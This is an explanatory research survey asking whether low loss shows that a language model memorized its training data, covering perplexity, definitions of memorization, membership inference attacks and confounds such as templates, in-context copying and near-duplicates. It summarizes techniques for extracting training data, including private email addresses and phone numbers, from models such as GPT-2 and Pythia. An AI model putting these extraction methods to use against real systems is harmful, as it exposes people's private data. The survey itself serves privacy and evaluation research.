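# Does low loss show that a language model memorized its training data?

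## What a loss value measures and what counts as memorization

Large language models are neural networks trained on large collections of web pages, books and code to predict text. Most of what they learn is general, such as grammar, facts and the usual format of an email. But a model can also store passages of its training data well enough to reproduce them word for word, which researchers call memorization. A model that does this can leak private details, reproduce copyrighted work, and get an inflated score on a test whose answers were in its training data.

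The easiest way to look for memorization is to check the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicted a text. A memorized passage should have a loss close to zero, so people often treat a loss close to zero as a sign of memorization, usually without enough support for that inference.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, while picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling.

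The loss of a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.9. The loss of a text is the average over its tokens. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is exp(mean loss) and carries the same information. A mean loss of 0.69 nats is a perplexity of 2, about as uncertain as a coin flip at every token, and a perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1. Both measures depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so they are poor for comparing models with different vocabularies.

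An evaluator can measure the loss of a known text without generating anything. The evaluator feeds in the whole text, the network outputs a probability distribution for the next token at every position in one pass, and the evaluator looks up the probability of each token that actually follows. Every prediction is based on the real preceding text, even where the model's most probable token was wrong. This is called teacher forcing, and it means that measuring loss takes very little compute. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used such passes to score overlapping windows along the whole length of 200 books, including roughly 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*.

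### From loss to generation probability

Split a text into a prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix of ℓ tokens. The probability that the model, sampling from the prefix, outputs exactly that suffix is the product of the suffix's token probabilities. A product of probabilities is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, and the sum of the logarithms is −ℓ times the mean loss. So:

generation probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_ℓ = exp(−ℓ × mean loss)

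Length sits in the exponent, and small differences in loss become enormous differences in what the model will actually output. For a 50-token suffix:

| Mean loss (nats per token) | Typical token probability | Generation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 0.138 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A model that assigns each correct token a probability of 61 percent predicts very well, but in practice it will never produce the passage. The third row shows the cut-off that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues chose for counting a book passage as extracted.

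The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across tokens. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 50-token suffix for which Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, ranked the correct token first at every position except one, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token there and never returns to the text. Sampling produces the suffix 16.2 percent of the time, which corresponds to a mean loss of only 0.036 nats per token.

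The formula holds only when the program samples from the model's full distribution. Hayes and colleagues, like many others, used top-k sampling with k = 40, which sets the probability of every token outside the 40 most probable to zero and rescales the rest. If even one token in a suffix ranks 41st, the suffix has a generation probability of zero, whatever its mean loss.

### Three things that "memorized" can mean

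The weakest notion is membership, which means only that a text was in the training data. Exact matching is too strict a test, since changing one comma would turn a member into a non-member. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a sequence as a member if the training data contains anything within a chosen edit distance of it. Membership is a fact about the dataset, and guessing it from the model's behaviour is called membership inference. A model cannot memorize a text that was not in its training data, and it retains only some of the texts that were. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes membership as necessary but not sufficient for extraction.

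Extractable memorization is defined by what a model generates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable with k tokens of context if some k-token prefix precedes it in the training data and the model, given that prefix, produces the string under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. Hayes and colleagues loosened the definition to allow repeated sampling, so that a text counts if the model has a probability of at least p of producing it at least once in n samples.

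Counterfactual memorization is about cause. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training text x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) given x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) given x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that training on S produces, and M measures how well that model predicts x. The first term is the average performance of models whose training data included x, the second that of models whose data did not. Zhang and colleagues took M to be the share of tokens the model guesses correctly. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, used log probability instead, and that version connects directly to loss. Divided by the number of tokens, it becomes

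mem(x) = (mean loss without x) − (mean loss with x)

An ordinary loss measurement gives only the second term. If that term is near zero, mem(x) could be anywhere from about zero to the full value of the first term, which nobody has measured.

Suppose the training data contains this invented notice once: "The Pellow Street Chess Club meets on Thursdays. A member who resigns must give Odile Marchbanks 41 days' notice. If you have any questions, please do not hesitate to contact us." We can illustrate the difference by comparing two suffixes from the notice, with made-up but plausible losses.

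| Suffix | Loss with the notice in training | Loss without it | Extractable | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "do not hesitate to contact us" (8 tokens) | 0.03 | 0.03 | yes | 0 |
| "Odile Marchbanks 41 days' notice" (12 tokens) | 1.9 | 5.2 | no | 3.3 |

Both suffixes were in the training data. The model generates the first with a probability of 79 percent, but it would do so without having trained on the notice, because thousands of other documents end the same way. The second has a generation probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, so no realistic amount of prompting would produce it. Yet the model predicts it far better than it could have without the notice. The first suffix has the lower loss, so ranking the two by loss would wrongly select it as the better evidence that the model learned something from the notice.

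Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real news data. Near-identical articles about new stock options, which differ mainly in the company and the numbers, scored around 0.04 on their measure, while a press report written in capitals scored 0.65. A famous speech with ten thousand copies online also scores close to zero if only one copy is removed from the training data, though few people would say the model has not memorized it. Anyone using a counterfactual therefore has to specify whether it removes only one document or every near-duplicate as well.

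A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a sequence that counts as memorized under one definition but not another. Given the start of a list of medical abbreviations, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model continued it verbatim, expanding SGOT to "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and carrying on to the next entry. The sequence occurs once in the training data, so by the extraction definition the model had memorized it from a single exposure. But an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it had trained on the sequence, produced the same continuation.

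Carlini and colleagues knew about the counterfactual definition but preferred their own because the counterfactual one requires training hundreds or thousands of models. That is a fair reason for their choice, but the two definitions still measure different quantities.

### The reversed conditional

According to Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, loss-based detection takes a loss near zero to reveal memorization because memorized tokens usually narrow the model's output to one confident prediction, which pushes the loss towards zero. Slonski objects that other mechanisms have the same effect on the output. Membership inference uses similar reasoning. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that an early method from 2018 used the raw loss on the assumption that texts from the training data have lower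 loss than others.

The claim "if memorized, then low loss" is about the probability that a memorized text has low loss. Detecting memorization from loss requires the probability that a low-loss text is memorized. Calculating this from the first probability with Bayes' rule also requires knowing how common memorization is and how often texts the model has not memorized get low loss.

Take 10,000 passages and suppose the model has memorized 1 percent of them. Of those 100, let 95 have near-zero loss. Of the other 9,900, let 4 percent have near-zero loss too, because they are boilerplate or lists or quotations from earlier in the same document. That makes 396. Then

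P(memorized, given low loss) = 95 / (95 + 396) ≈ 0.19

Four out of five low-loss passages are false alarms, even though the test catches 95 percent of the memorized ones. Low loss is still evidence of memorization, since it raises the probability from 1 percent to 19 percent. The result depends heavily on the invented inputs. If only 0.1 percent of the passages that weren't memorized had low loss, the probability would be 91 percent. If instead the model had memorized a fifth of the collection, it would be 86 percent. An evaluator cannot determine from a loss value alone which of these situations applies.

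Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised the same issue for membership inference in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. Experiments typically use equal numbers of members and non-members, but in practice members may be a small fraction of the candidates. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) assume that 10 percent of candidates are members and require that 95 percent of flagged candidates be members. Their formula then implies that a test must flag members at 171 times the rate at which it flags non-members. They were writing about classifiers, but the calculation also applies to language models.

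Tiwari and colleagues also use Bayes' rule, but to explain where the false alarms come from. The probability of a suffix s after a prefix p is P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p). It can be high because s is common everywhere, as when "The murder was committed by" leads to "John Doe", or because s is tied to this particular prefix. They count only the second case as memorization. This distinction is useful, but it rules out only one of several other explanations for a high probability. A suffix that repeats a sentence from the prompt is also tied to its prefix, even though it may never have appeared in the training data.

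### Two questions for any test

Even a rough estimate of what the model would have predicted without this text, the 4 percent in the example above, is useful. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with passages from its own training data, and it completed 40 percent of them exactly. GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on different data, completed about 6 percent of the same passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The comparison helps distinguish passages GPT-Neo memorized from those it could have completed without seeing them in training, although GPT-2 also learned from web text and could have memorized some of the 6 percent.

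A low-loss test can also miss memorized text. In the chess club notice, it misses the name Odile Marchbanks, the one detail the model could only have got from that page. Real cases may be common. By comparing books in the training data with later books by the same writers, Cooper and colleagues (2026) could support claims of memorization for 50-token passages with generation probabilities of around 10⁻²¹. That corresponds to a mean loss of nearly 1 nat per token, well above zero. So the inference's premise, that memorized text has almost no loss, is true of only some memorized text.

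## Loss statistics on ordinary text

In 2018 Yeom and colleagues used raw loss for a very simple membership test, which classifies a text as training data if its loss falls below a chosen threshold. But texts vary in how easy they are for any model to predict, whether or not they were in the training data, and *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the test's many false positives to this variation. Most later methods still use the loss but try to correct it for how easy the text is to predict.

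### Ranking GPT-2's output by perplexity

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2's loss was only about 10 percent lower on its training data than on held-out text, so no loss threshold could separate the two in general, but the researchers were looking for exceptions.

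In "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021), Carlini et al. generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2 and read those with the lowest perplexity. They found the full text of the MIT software licence and several hundred copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. All the memorized text they identified this way had probably appeared in the training data many times. Most of the low-perplexity samples that were not memorized repeated a phrase, such as "I love you". After a few repeats the next one is nearly certain, so the mean loss approaches zero as the repetition continues.

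For a second attempt they added two more sets of 200,000 samples. One used a high sampling temperature for the first 20 tokens, which makes unusual openings more likely, and the other started from a few tokens of web text. They ranked each set by six statistics, took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each ranking, and checked these by web search and then, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, they confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages. The hits per 100 candidates, for five of the six statistics, were:

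| Ranking statistic | Plain sampling | High temperature at the start | Web-text openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Perplexity compared with the lowercased text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Perplexity compared with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Perplexity compared with compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Perplexity alone had the fewest hits in all three columns, by a wide margin in two of them. The window statistic is also plain perplexity, but measured only over the stretch of the sample where it is lowest. The other three measure whether the loss is low compared with something else. One of these, the comparison with compressed size, had the most hits in every column.

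### What each correction removes

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) uses one notation for the common membership inference methods. L(x) is the model's loss on text x, and a lower score suggests that x was in the training data.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Loss | L(x) |
| Reference model | L(x) − loss of a second model on x |
| zlib | L(x) ÷ size of x after compression |
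| Neighbours | L(x) − average loss on slightly altered copies of x |
| Min-K% | average loss of the K percent least likely tokens in x |

The reference model's loss stands in for the missing term in counterfactual memorization, which is the loss the target model would have had on x without training on it. This works only if the reference model resembles the target model but did not train on x. If it also trained on x, subtracting its loss removes the evidence of memorization. If it trained on a different mix of sources, the difference in loss partly reflects the text's subject matter. Duan and colleagues found that most of the reference models they tried did badly, and they point out that independently collected web datasets naturally overlap.

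The zlib program is a file compressor that replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier copy. Forty repetitions of "I love you" compress to almost nothing, so dividing by the compressed size raises their score and drops them from the ranking. But zlib uses only information in the text itself. It compresses the MIT licence about as much as any other page of English, so the licence still looks suspiciously easy for GPT-2. Consistent with this, the zlib ranking in the GPT-2 experiments often found news headlines and licence files but only one random-looking string, such as a long identifier. Comparisons with the two smaller GPT-2 models found 13 and 10 such strings.

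The neighbour method swaps some words for plausible alternatives and checks how much the loss rises. If the model has learned only the general subject, the altered copies should have nearly the same loss as the original. The method fails on stock phrases, because changing "hesitate" in "please do not hesitate to contact us" raises the loss sharply even if the model did not learn the phrase from any particular document. A variant always makes the same change, lowercasing the text, instead of swapping words.

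According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), Min-K% relies on the intuition that unseen texts are more likely to contain outlier tokens, to which a model assigns very low probability. Training on a text should raise the probability of those tokens.

Take an invented line from a timetable, "The ferry to Skerrow leaves at 6:52". Suppose it was in the target model's training data but not in the reference model's, and that the token losses, in nats, are:

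| | The | ferry | to | Sker | row | leaves | at | 6 | : | 52 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.6 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Reference | 1.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

A mean loss of 2.6 is unremarkable, so a plain threshold would not flag this line. The reference method gives 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4, and nearly all of that difference comes from the place name and the minutes. Min-K% with K = 20 averages the losses of the two least likely tokens, "Sker" and "ferry", and gives 6.65. A model that had never seen the line would score about 7.6, as the reference model does, so the gap is about 0.95, more than double the gap in mean loss. But someone who has only the target model would not have the 7.6 for comparison.

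The stock phrase "do not hesitate to contact us" has a loss of 0.03 under both models. The difference is zero, so the reference method correctly leaves it unflagged. Min-K% wrongly flags it because even the phrase's least likely tokens are easy to predict. Scoring only those tokens concentrates the signal, but it does not correct for how common the text is.

A later variant, Min-K%++, also accounts for how predictable the token at each position is. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 60 possible minutes, each has a loss of 4.1, so the loss of 4.0 for "52" is not evidence either way. Min-K%++ takes each token's log probability, subtracts the average that the model's own distribution implies at that position, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the lowest K percent of the results. This corrects for tokens nobody could predict, but it still doesn't compare the model's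 predictions with another model's.

### Members against non-members

Researchers usually summarize a membership test by its AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claiming that a particular document was in the training data requires a stricter measure, the share of members the test correctly identifies while wrongly flagging only 1 or 5 percent of non-members.

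Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public collection called the Pile. Members came from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. On Wikipedia text, attacks on the largest model had an AUC of 0.516 for plain loss, 0.517 for Min-K%, 0.520 for neighbours, 0.524 for zlib and 0.579 for the reference method. No attack reached 0.6 on any source except code from GitHub, where plain loss reached 0.678 and zlib 0.690.

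One reason the attacks do poorly is that these models made only about one pass over a huge dataset. The attacks worked better on models that had made more passes over their data. Another reason is that non-members often share wording with the training data. On average, 41 percent of the seven-word sequences in a non-member from the biomedical literature also appeared somewhere in the training data. Keeping only non-members with at most 20 percent overlap raised the AUC of plain loss on that source from 0.506 to 0.780. The AUC rose because the remaining non-members were chosen for being unlike the training data, which made them easier to tell apart from it, and not because the attack had improved.

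Much of the apparent success of loss tests came from easier comparisons of this kind. The best-known benchmark, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A model trained between those dates could have seen only the first group. But the groups also differ in topic, and a model would have higher loss on text about later events even if it had memorized nothing. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680 for plain loss and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference method.

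In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to identify training members from the text alone, without using the model. On WikiMIA, the best published attack, Min-K%++, identified 43.2 percent of members at a 5 percent false-positive rate. A rule based only on the dates mentioned in the text identified 52.3 percent, and a simple classifier on word counts identified 94.7 percent. Text-only methods beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets the paper examined. Even a one-month gap between members and non-members gave a small advantage, because arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4". *SoK* (2024), released the same week by another group, reports the same problem in six datasets.

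A high score on such a benchmark can't be evidence of memorization, or even of membership, because it could come entirely from properties of the text that are visible without the model. The attacks may still extract something from the model, but the benchmark can't show whether they do.

Splitting data fairly into members and non-members is hard once a model has been trained. A common repair removes non-members that overlap with the training set, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why this introduces a new difference between the two groups. When a rare document has two copies, one remains if both were in the training set, but the repair removes the non-member copy if only one was. The paper cites a word-count classifier that reached an AUC of 0.86 on some splits repaired this way.

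Wang and colleagues solved this problem by taking a Pythia checkpoint from step 97,000, before the model had finished its first pass over the data, and using text from before that step as members and text from after it as non-members. The training program had shuffled the data, so the two groups differ only by chance, and text-only classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. On models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, plain loss scored between 0.506 and 0.513. Min-K%, Min-K%++, zlib and two other attacks did no better, and none was significantly above chance. This is the cleanest test of reference-free loss statistics on ordinary web text that a model saw about once, though Wang and colleagues allow that attacks may still work on particular subsets such as code.

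### The strongest attacks

Near-chance results could mean either that training on a text once barely changes its loss or that the statistics are too crude to detect the change. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their attack, LiRA, uses 128 reference models trained on random halves of a text collection. For any text, about half of the reference models trained on it and half did not, so their losses form two distributions. LiRA tests which distribution better fits the target model's loss. Because this comparison is specific to each text, a text is no longer mistaken for training data just because it is easy to predict.

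It worked, but not very well. For models trained for one pass over the amount of data recommended for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend as models grew. For a 140-million-parameter model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. Training on a text therefore has a detectable effect that the statistics that need less compute miss, but the effect is small after one pass.

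Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.2 percent of the positions with their own documents. They had matched these documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document from each pair to include. The institute's original model, trained without these documents, serves as a near-perfect reference.

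For documents the model had not seen before, one exposure lowered the loss by an average of 0.022 nats per token compared with the paired document left out of training. This difference is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in loss between texts, and attacks without a reference model stayed within 0.07 AUC of chance. Using the original run as the reference raised the AUC to 0.767, but at a 1 percent false-positive rate this attack identified only 3.8 percent of members.

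Low loss is an unreliable sign of membership partly because training on some arXiv papers also lowers the model's loss on others. Loss on arXiv papers outside the training data fell by 0.042 nats per token, which was more than the additional drop for papers in the training data. Setting a separate threshold for each source and standardizing each token's score both improve detection. With both, Banaei and colleagues identified 31.4 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate. However, they added these refinements after settling on their main analysis, and separate thresholds require known non-members from every source.

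These are the best figures for single exposure in pretraining, but they only weakly support a claim about one document. If one candidate in ten were a member, about 30 percent of the documents that the plain version flags would be members, and about 78 percent of those that the refined version flags. Both are well below the 95 percent standard from Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer.

Membership is easier to detect with more text or more exposures. Averaging scores over 20 documents that were either all in the training data or all outside it gave an AUC of 0.990. For a paper that the model trained on repeatedly, the attack needed between four and eight exposures to catch most members at a 1 percent false-positive rate. An attacker doesn't need the exact twin, since a run with the same recipe but a different data order recovered 92 percent of the AUC advantage over chance.

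Higher AUCs reported in 2026 come from easier settings. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) reports mean AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 for two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The models had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset, and the attack compares each one with its own checkpoint from just before fine-tuning. That checkpoint is close to an ideal reference, but such a reference is rarely available when the text in question comes from pretraining data.

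Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, attack commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities. They ask the model to continue the text ten times at each word, and estimate the word's probability from how often it or a similar word comes next. They then compare the text's estimated likelihood after a prompt of known members with its likelihood after a prompt of known non-members. On average, the attack identified 42.0 percent of members at a 5 percent false-positive rate across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. But the test set was WikiMIA-25, a newer benchmark of the WikiMIA type with 120 members and 120 non-members, and the baselines they list are all other attacks on the model. Given the results of Das and colleagues, the attack should also be compared with a text-only classifier before the 42 percent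 is taken as a fact about the models.

### Texts a model has seen and texts it can reproduce

A loss statistic that is poor at detecting whether a text was in the training data could still identify the few texts a model has memorized. *MoPe* (2023) describes loss attacks on models trained in a single pass over their data as extremely poor on average but able to identify specific memorized points.

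Hayes and colleagues tested whether a 140-million-parameter model could reproduce the texts with the strongest membership scores. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, 713 were in its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and measured the probability of the next 50. The most extractable of the 713 would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 100,000 per attempt, or a mean loss of 0.23 nats per token. The attack had detected that training lowered the loss on these texts, but not far enough for the model to output any of them in practice.

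A membership test can also fail on a model that has memorized some of its training data. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) scored texts by sampling continuations from the Pythia models. Adding these scores to a text-only classifier did not significantly improve its ability to identify training data. Maricato then took 500 training documents that contain an email address or telephone number, prompted the 6.9-billion-parameter model with the text just before it, and drew 32 samples. For 83 of the documents, the model produced the exact address or number after this text but not after an unrelated prompt.

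Averaging over all members hides those 83 cases. The unrelated prompt rules out addresses that the model outputs whatever the prompt, but not addresses it could copy from earlier in the real prompt or infer from a person's name there. Even so, near-chance membership results don't show that a model has memorized nothing, because they describe typical text and memorization after one exposure is unusual.

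### Memorized text with unremarkable loss

Averaging also hides memorization within a single document. Suppose a 256-token sample contains a memorized 50-token passage with a loss of 0.05, and the rest has a loss of 3. The mean is 2.4, which looks like the loss of ordinary prose. Carlini and colleagues therefore tried using the lowest perplexity in any 50-token window. With plain sampling, this method found 33 memorized samples, compared with 9 for whole-sample perplexity.

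Small edits have a similar effect. Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in texts from the training data and applied the reference method at a threshold that flags 10 percent of true non-members. It flagged less than 1 percent of the edited texts. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose that membership should allow for a small edit distance. Under that definition, the test missed nearly all of these members.

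Loss can also keep rising after recall has stopped falling. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models on a batch of new text exactly once, then continued training on the usual data while repeatedly testing the models on that batch. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top guess. The share of memorized tokens dropped quickly and then levelled off, while perplexity on the batch kept rising. This can happen because a token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 can still be the top guess, even though its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.92. Someone who tracked only the loss would conclude that the model was still forgetting.

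It is less clear how much of the level part is memory. The measure counts every token that any competent model would guess correctly without having memorized it, and larger models, which levelled off higher, guess more of those tokens correctly. The rising perplexity may also have little to do with the batch, because a model that passes over the same 103 million tokens dozens of times tends to become overconfident about everything else. The best sign of real retention is that training on the batch several times raised the level by on the order of one percentage point. Tirumala and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is limited because it ignores confidence and duplicates.

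In one case, loss detects memorization that a generation test misses. In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024) followed sequences that Pythia 1B saw only once in the stretch of training they examined. They prompted successive checkpoints with 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn the model's greedy continuation into the true next 64. Some sequences needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 at a later checkpoint, though the model had not seen them again in between. They then added small random noise to the weights of the step-10,000 model, 200 times over, and kept the best result for each sequence. This recovered many of the sequences that later checkpoints would reproduce, but not sequences that stayed unmemorized or that the model had yet to see.

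The researchers call the returning sequences latent memories. At step 10,000, greedy decoding did not reproduce these sequences correctly, but their loss was already much lower than that of the other groups, so the researchers propose using loss to find them.

A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that the text is predictable. One printed example is an open-access licence notice from a journal article, where most of the wording is standard and the prompt includes the author's name. The researchers chose the latent sequences because a later checkpoint could complete them, which favours predictable text, but they did not choose the unseen sequences that way. Predictable text would also have low loss and be easy to recover after a small change to the weights. A fairer control would be sequences that a later checkpoint completes equally well before training on them, such as the list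 of medical abbreviations that a Pythia checkpoint continued correctly before training on it.

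## Other reasons a model predicts a text confidently

Models predict many tokens with near-zero loss even in text they have never seen. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. They then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model had predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, and grouped tokens that would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. In many of the groups, predicting the tokens required the same recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

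One easily predicted token is weak evidence of memorization. A 50-token passage has near-zero mean loss only if almost every token in it is easy to predict, which is rarely true of ordinary prose. The causes below, often in combination, can make a whole passage that easy to predict.

### Common phrases, names and unfinished words

Common names can be as easy to predict as the stock phrase at the end of the chess club notice. Tiwari and colleagues give the examples of "special prosecutor" followed by "Leon Jaworski" and "a tributary to" followed by "Saginaw Bay". The prefix narrows the choice to a few names, and the right one appears in many places in the training data. The model learned Jaworski's name from that data, but this doesn't show that it learned the particular page where an evaluator found the phrase.

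A model can often predict the end of a name from its beginning, even when it could not have predicted the name itself. Tokenizers split less common words into pieces, so "windowpane" might become "window", "p" and "ane". Hardly any other English word starts with "windowp", so the last piece is easy to predict. Suppose a rare four-token surname has token losses of 6.0, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The mean is about 1.5, although the model assigned the name a low probability. Text full of chemical names, web addresses or long variable names therefore tends to have a lower mean loss than its content would suggest.

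An evaluator can make a text easier to predict by ending the prompt in the middle of a word. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt stops after "bic" in a list of HIV drugs, and Pythia 6.9B supplies "tegravir". The prompt already included the hardest token of "bictegravir" to predict. Starting the text to be predicted at the beginning of a word avoids this problem.

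### Templates, counting and repetition

A template has fixed wording and a few slots. The model learns the wording from other texts that use the template, and the prompt often contains what goes in the slots. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, the prompt was a fragment of Java code that mentioned an "ExternalMembershipManager" and began a method to fetch it. The model completed that method and began the matching method for changing the value. Java programmers write such pairs constantly, and only the variable's name differs from one pair to the next.

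To continue a counting sequence, a model needs a rule and a starting point. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, list a Pythia completion that runs "181 182 183" and so on up to 202. Huang and colleagues give a harder example, a table in which every number is one higher than the number above it. After the row "265 3586 3587 3602 3601", the model continued correctly for several rows.

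Repetition is even easier to predict, and many real sequences combine it with counting. One example from Prashanth and colleagues repeats "Turkish Third Football League season Promotion and relegation" while the years advance from 1970–71 to 1971–72 and so on. Models also have to learn to count from training data, but they can learn it from any lists and then continue a list that no training document contains.

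### Copying from the prompt

Language models can also repeat text that appears earlier in the same prompt. Induction heads are mainly responsible for this. They are a kind of attention head, a component that brings information from earlier positions to the position where the model is making its prediction.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, explain the mechanism with the word "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". Early layers of the network record the preceding token at each position. When "w" appears a second time, an induction head locates the token that followed an earlier "w", which is "ax", and raises its probability. The same step then raises the probability of "wing" after "ax".

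A model can copy text from earlier in its context even when that text cannot have been in the training data. Feucht and colleagues had models copy lists of random tokens. When they disabled the attention heads that copy single tokens in Llama-2-7B, it could no longer copy these lists, but it could still copy lists of English words. A second set of heads, which they call concept induction heads, copies the meaning of whole words. With 32 of the token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. The separation between the two sets of heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

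In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to distinguish patterned letter strings, such as XHXH, from random ones. Disabling just three of the model's 1,024 attention heads cut recall on the patterned strings by more than 75 percent.

In-context copying affects any loss measurement that uses a long stretch of preceding text. If a contract states a clause twice, the second statement will have very low loss whether or not the model trained on the contract. Prompts that ask a model to repeat a text are the extreme case. To guard against copying, Huang and colleagues discard any prompt that already contains the first eight tokens of the true continuation. This removes exact repeats, but it lets through a list of font files in which "batang14.bdf batang14b.bdf"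 is followed by the same names with 16 and then 18 in place of 14. It would also let through a continuation whose translation is already in the prompt, and Feucht and colleagues found that concept induction heads are important for translating words.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

A model may have learned a passage from other copies of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted where it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. Retrained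 models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

They chose a few of the surviving sequences at random and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data, differing by fewer than 20 edits. They also tried a much stricter filter, deleting any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. About 1 percent of the sequences survived. Famous quotations had survived the exact filter, but the sequences that survived the strict one were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. GPT-2 XL, which had trained on different data, could also complete a larger share of the strict filter's survivors than of the exact filter's.

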